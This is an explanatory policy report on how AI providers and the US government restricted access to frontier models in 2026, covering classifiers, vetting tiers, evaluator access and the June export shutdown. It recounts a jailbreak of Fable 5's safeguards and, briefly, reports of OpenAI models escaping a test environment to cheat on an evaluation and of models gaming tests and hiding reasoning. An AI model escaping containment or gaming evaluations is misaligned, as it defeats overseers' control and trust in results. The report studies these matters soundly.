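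AI models also change much faster than navigation signals, so an AI project that took 18 years, as Galileo did, would be obsolete long before it opened. An exclusion as long as Iran's, which lasted almost four years, would cover several generations of models. But a restriction on a single model quickly matters less once better models are on sale, provided that the excluded users can buy them.

AI customers can switch providers one at a time, which Russian banks could not do. Nayara's switch to a new email provider for a few days is therefore a closer guide to how an AI customer would switch. But email services are much the same everywhere, while a customer who needs the most capable AI model may find no equivalent at any price.

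The encryption case is a closer match when a capable model's weights are public, because anyone can then run the model, just as anyone could use published mathematics. FREAK and Logjam were possible because old, weakened ciphers remained on servers, which is less of a danger with hosted models. Operators had to remove those ciphers from millions of separate servers, whereas a provider can retire a weakened version of its model from its own computers in a day. However, the provider does not control the workarounds customers build when they lack the full version.

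## What the providers' own access rules say

OpenAI set the precedent for holding back a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, so everyone could eventually download the same model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted the delay would help much, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent. In 2026, providers began to offer different versions of one hosted model to different groups, with no date for giving everyone the least restricted version.

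### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find software flaws that the best human bug hunters would struggle to spot. Unlike earlier models, it could also write exploits, which are code that uses such flaws to break into systems. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme in which they used the model to search their own software for flaws.

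On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test depends on how many people rely on the software, not on how much the organisation earns, so a non-profit that maintains a widely used component could qualify alongside a power company. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates.

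In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such capabilities. It admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled because Anthropic had first wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, while those it launched were strong but imprecise and blocked much harmless work.

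Glasswing's members received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Before 9 June, only some organisations had access to a Mythos-class model. After that, almost anyone could use one, but only approved organisations could use it without the cyber safeguards. Three days later, the government's order interrupted service for both groups.

### What happens to a request

At launch, Anthropic used classifiers to check requests before Fable 5 answered them, looking for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. For example, a programmer who asked Fable 5 in June 2026 to write an exploit for a web server flaw could have been switched to Opus 4.8, which had its own safeguards and might have declined.

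*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the same request sent through the API was instead refused outright unless users had set up their software to retry with Opus 4.8. Businesses with products built on Fable 5 therefore had to plan for requests that returned no answer.

Anthropic kept requests and answers for 30 days, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. It promised not to train models on them, to log every time a person looked at them, and to delete them afterwards in almost all cases. Stored records help reveal attackers who split a job into innocent-looking requests. But the rule also applied to businesses that did not want Anthropic to store their data. Anthropic later began building a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the newer Fable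 models without data retention.

Anthropic says the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the rate could be much higher for people who work in the covered fields. If biologists ran 4 per cent of all sessions and triggered a classifier in every one, while nobody else triggered any, the overall rate would be only 4 per cent.

The safeguards did well in tests that Anthropic arranged. It offered outsiders rewards for breaking them, and in more than 1,000 hours of trying, none found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

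Fable 5 was designed to detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make itself less useful, at first without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and said it was concerned that helping with such requests could speed up AI development as a whole. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however frustrating, but singles out the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

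Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised. Researchers who don't know that an answer was deliberately made worse may blame their experiment, but a visible notice lets them switch to another model. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether.

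### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocked area a "safety margin". The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss dangerous requests. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because they reach only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

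Anthropic considered the reported jailbreak minor, but to resolve the dispute behind the June order, it trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic defends its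 approach by arguing that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic announced alongside Fable 5.1 in September that users of its coding tool would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this drop to a rule change, which lets the public use the model to find flaws but not to write exploits for them. The drop therefore reflects both more accurate safeguards and a looser policy. Anthropic reported both the 85 and the 60 per cent figures as reductions and did not say how many harmless requests its classifiers still stop.

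Because the Fable and Mythos versions are the same model, the difference between their test scores shows roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. On a set of scientific computing tasks, the next versions scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent. These losses on general work are modest, but the loss in restricted fields is far larger by design. In Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers set to block.

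### Vetting for Mythos 5.2

The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available through two trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Approval covers one field only, so a bank's security team that passes the cyber checks is still subject to the biology safeguards. This limits the damage if Anthropic misjudges someone or a thief takes over an account.

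Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer |
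| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts. Both also describe their security work. Most of this costs little to check, which may explain why Anthropic can admit volunteers and freelance bug hunters, whose applications would not justify an expensive review.

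Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised proof, such as public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, publish information about its services and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Someone working alone can't apply. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. All tiers forbid certain uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

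A rejected applicant can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

People who can't or won't go through vetting have another option. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users receive only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a proposed repair, and that the product rejects requests to carry out an attack. Because Anthropic restricts the model's output, it can worry less about who is using the model. A small company gets much of the defensive benefit, although a list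 of flaws in someone else's code would also interest an attacker.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI opened its programme to more people early on. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, launched earlier that year. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this expansion with Glasswing, which it reports had about 40 members. Users who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model that refused fewer sensitive security tasks. According to SecurityBrief US, OpenAI reasoned that cyber tools can serve both attack and defence, so access should depend on who uses them and how.

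The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to organisations. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval even within Red. OpenAI is working to give Blue members lighter safeguards on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so some of the differences between the tiers may be temporary.

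Individual applicants need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, which is a small device they must have with them to sign in. The key protects approved accounts from being stolen by attackers. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

Applicants have little recourse. Some who fail the identity check get another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue members after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It accepted the blame and apologised, but those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

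Google began with the most closed arrangement of the three. When it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July for governments and trusted partners, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on come first, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws, with publicly available models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record.

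| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Who may apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations and governments; individuals for Blue | Governments and organisations, through a Google Cloud account team |
| What the provider checks | Identity, account security and type of work; past work for higher tiers | Identity, account security and intended use; organisations' cyber capabilities | Security history, ethical record |
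| What approval unlocks | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber blocks | Fewer refusals on general models; special cyber models in Red | A Gemini model built for cyber defence |
| Use on behalf of clients | With separate approval | Not under Daybreak | Partners may not share or resell access |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | Sometimes another attempt; support staff cannot override or explain | No appeal stated |

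All three providers deny individuals access to their strongest offensive tools. This is understandable, since an organisation has premises, staff and a reputation to lose, but people working alone do much of the research in security.

### The case for tiers and the objections

Without tiers, a provider would have to give a dangerous capability to everyone or to no one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable and potentially harmful. It considers it a mistake either to release every new capability without restriction or to lock down low-risk systems because of worries about the frontier. Fable 5 is a reasonable example in favor of this approach. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out, Anthropic released a public version less than three months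 after it had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

The split also didn't immediately take anything away from existing users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the safeguards overeager but notes that customers could ignore Fable 5 and keep using Opus 4.8 on the old terms. This argument holds only while the older model remains competitive, because a security researcher gains little from keeping it once rivals and opponents have moved to newer ones.

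The criteria for approval are the weakest part of these schemes. In October, Anthropic listed factors that could lead it to refuse an organisation, including an applicant's work and identity, the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. By early December the programme's page no longer contained the list. An applicant refused because of its country's laws can't fix that by improving its application, and is now less likely to learn why it was refused.

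Providers have a reason to keep their fraud tests secret, because an impostor who knows how an identity check works can prepare for it. That doesn't justify hiding which kinds of organisation are eligible. Anthropic's detailed public list of evidence for Red Team Access suggests that it can publish a good deal without trouble. None of the three providers' pages describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

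Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to the checks that banks run on their customers, which are stricter for those whose activity looks unusual. Helton, who works in security, can't tell whether Anthropic is protecting the public or protecting itself from liability. The motive matters because a company worried about blame has reason to drop any customer it has doubts about, as correspondent banks did. So far the providers' behaviour is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI admit individuals to their lower tiers but not their higher ones, and Google's programme takes only organisations. A company interested only in avoiding blame might not bother to admit individuals at all.

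A related complaint is that the rules favour the providers' own business. All three programmes work through customer accounts, and Google sends applicants to its cloud sales organisation. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into its highest tier without a new review for current models. Its blocks on distillation and its brief hidden block on AI development hindered potential competitors as well as dangerous actors. However, OpenAI warns customers that a purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and providers risk losing paying customers when they block harmless requests.

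Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was loosening its rules and reducing interruptions perhaps a week before publishing the prospectus for its share listing. But Anthropic had promised in June to narrow the safeguards, and OpenAI was limiting the release of its Astra model while also preparing to sell shares. Commercial pressure probably affected how fast Anthropic acted, though the dates alone don't prove it.

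Company documents cannot settle these questions because they state the rules without recording individual decisions. To find favouritism, an outsider would need to know who applied, whom the company refused and whether it had accepted similar applicants who spent more. To judge the safeguards, the outsider would need an estimate of how much misuse got through, but a provider can count only the misuse it notices. A provider can also change its rules at any time, as the removal of the list of reasons shows.

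### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can check part of this, such as whether a model is as dangerous as its developer believes and whether the classifiers hold. They need access of their own, and nobody has agreed how much. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report, point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and describe three levels:

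- With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, as a customer does. They see only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Evaluators may also be able to train it further on their own data.
- White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal test results.

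Deeper access allows better tests but creates more ways for a model to leak. Evaluators with black-box access may misjudge why a model behaves as it does. White-box access gives them the files that a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal, which they may keep on less secure computers than the developer's. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators agree on common access levels, match each level to its risks and limit access to the time a test needs. Google funded the project and so has an interest in the result, but the report also criticises developers whose restrictions prevent meaningful tests.

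Fable 5 shows why evaluators need more than ordinary customer access. Giving it hacking tasks mostly tested the classifier. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 took over flagged tasks and the software recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could publish one score for the work of two models. Evaluators needed Mythos 5 to test the underlying model, and *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, noted that no independent evaluations of it were available at launch. Evaluators therefore rely on companies to grant them the access they need to check those companies' claims.

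### Keeping the strongest models inside

In August, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks and which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell, so it doesn't necessarily consider an unreleased model too dangerous to release.

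On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether their strongest models could ever be safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the debate. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They worried that training rewards models for gaming tests and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

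OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* gives Anthropic's reply, which was that a model can still be dangerous if it never leaves the company. Anthropic added that it was prepared to delay or withhold models even if this cost it ground to competitors. The sources were anonymous, and later press coverage mostly repeats the Axios story, so it adds little independent support. Still, neither company denied in its reply that the debate was taking place.

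Anthropic's point about internal use is strong. Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but many of the employees' fears were about the model acting against its developer's wishes, which it can do without customers. According to IBTimes UK, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Internal use also gives the developer sole use of its best tool, including for building the next model, and gives outside defenders no chance to prepare for what the model can do.

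Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal between release and secrecy, which is to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without giving the public their full capabilities. Claude Security already works in roughly this way for software flaws. Customers would get a model's results without being able to query it freely, and the provider would decide which problems they could use it for.

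## The US government's intervention in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. The US government then began to take part in those decisions. This was a sharp change for an administration that had opposed AI regulation and, on its first day, scrapped a Biden-era rule requiring AI developers to give officials their safety test results. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the new approach a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House dealt with companies case by case and never spelled out the rules.

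### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caused concern in Washington. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models.

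The system starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners.

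The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. RUSI calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview". If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public would get it after the partner stage, and the order sets no maximum length for that stage.

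Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a site that covers national security law, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The disclaimer would therefore give a company little protection if an agency used a different power against it.

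Other parts of the order aimed to widen access. Section 2 directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle.

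### The Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that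 a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to exclude foreigners was to switch off both models for everyone. The two sides disagree about what led up to the letter. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, while an anonymous White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

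The letter was poorly suited to the danger that prompted it. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. Suspending Mythos 5, whose approved users needed no jailbreak, deprived defenders of a tool without fixing the vulnerability in Fable 5. The mismatch may have arisen because the law available to officials concerns exports.

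The legal basis was also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets the department tell a particular person that certain exports need a licence.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the letter fits these rules, because it is hard to say what the provider of a hosted model has exported. The government could argue that each answer is an export, but the letter named no controlled answers and placed a licence requirement on the two models themselves. Any answers it might have targeted did not yet exist, and the department's export office has said that potential access to technology is not a release. As an alternative, the essay considers adding the models to the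 department's list of controlled items. Anthropic and the government settled the matter privately, which left the legal theory untested.

### Anthropic's comparison test

Anthropic argued from the first day that the bypass revealed nothing special, and later tested this by giving weaker models the same tasks. It found that several, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could also write code to exploit one of them. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the letter could not have kept this ability from people abroad.

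The test undermines the stated reason for the shutdown, but it has limits. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and gave no figures for how often each model succeeded or how many attempts it needed. It had also described the flaws as minor and previously known. Finding a known flaw is weak evidence that a model can find new ones, so the Amazon demonstration revealed little about Fable 5's most dangerous capabilities. For the same reason, the weaker models' success reveals little about whether the bypass might have unlocked harder tasks with more work.

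Attempts to break the safeguards provide better evidence on that question, and they had produced no universal jailbreak before the launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI had a favourable view of a product that another part of the department had shut down. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

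### How the shutdown ended

Talks continued through June, including around the G7 summit in Évian. After meeting company leaders there, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, a figure from DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

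Foreigners could use Fable 5 again, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it to its foreign Glasswing partners. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

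Anthropic described its side in more detail. Besides training the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, it promised the following:

- Government testers would get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Anthropic's engineers would work alongside them.
- Anthropic would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
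- It would set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government research.

Some of this extended nearly two years of joint work between Anthropic and the government, so not everything on the list was a concession made to get the models back. The government's concessions are harder to identify. It dropped the restriction on Fable 5, but the public never saw the government's evidence or learned what would trigger another order.

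The dispute showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could discover the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, but it would not settle who decides the score when a company and the government disagree.

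### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own release while Fable 5 was offline. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the new GPT-5.6 models with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to stagger the launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, by releasing its strongest new model, Sol, to about 20 organisations.

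OpenAI said it shared the names of customers with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it.

Sol did not need such treatment under OpenAI's own rules, because it stayed below the top level for hacking on the company's scale of dangerous abilities. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI said it ran the preview at the government's request and did not want this to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and developers.

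CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the "green light" for a general release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

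The government continued to take part in choosing users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report from 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their cyber programmes. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

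The agencies finished their framework by the beginning of August, roughly on time. On 4 August the White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It did not plan to let anyone else read the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision baffling and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

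Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, since an early version may behave differently from the final one.

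The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This spares researchers and small companies a burden, but it weakens the security argument for the framework. Developers that publish their models' weights cannot recall them, yet they face less scrutiny than developers that can still switch their models off. The exclusion would matter much more if open-weight models caught up with closed ones than if they stayed far behind.

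The government has ordinary reasons to keep parts of such a scheme secret. A published hacking benchmark could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may become a trusted partner or how a company can contest a decision. The Atlantic Council similarly accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but not the criteria that expose a company to restrictions.

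Keeping the framework secret also gives large companies an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that only large companies had read it. A start-up that hasn't seen the rules can't design a model or a security system to meet them.

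The partner list also caused confusion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that outsiders did not know which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could. By September, membership was one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, in the words of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. A bank or hospital that wanted a covered model before its release could ask a provider or an official, but could not look up the requirements.

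The reviews went ahead. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior official defended a request that British testers wait for American ones, describing it as the policy for "every new frontier model".

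### The White House accord and the position in December

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor. Each also agreed to have a committee of independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

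Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law, but there are no penalties for now. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) adds that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

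The accord addresses the danger of models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. None of the four measures concerns who may use a model, and the accord leaves the partner list and the classified threshold unchanged. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

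After officials met the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. If the auditors publish their findings, the audits could eventually provide some of the independent evidence that was missing from the disputes in June.

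### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. The Commerce Department's letter fit this definition because it made foreign access to two named models illegal without a licence. The disagreement is about what came afterwards, when companies held back models and consulted the government without a legal order to do so.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | Framework since August |
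|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bar to access | Yes, for foreign nationals | No | No |
| Who chose the early users | Government approved about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | Government cleared about 20 of OpenAI's customers | Companies and government together |
| Public criteria | None | None | None |
| Consequence of refusing | Breach of export law | None stated | None stated |

A White House official cited the legal position, saying that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that all testing and meetings are voluntary. This accurately describes the framework but overstates what the order does, because the order's disclaimer does not affect other laws.

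Adam Conner argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did, because the administration now influences the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He says the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, so the later cooperation is voluntary in name only. He imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's, or delaying a model while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes on sale. He does not allege that either has happened.

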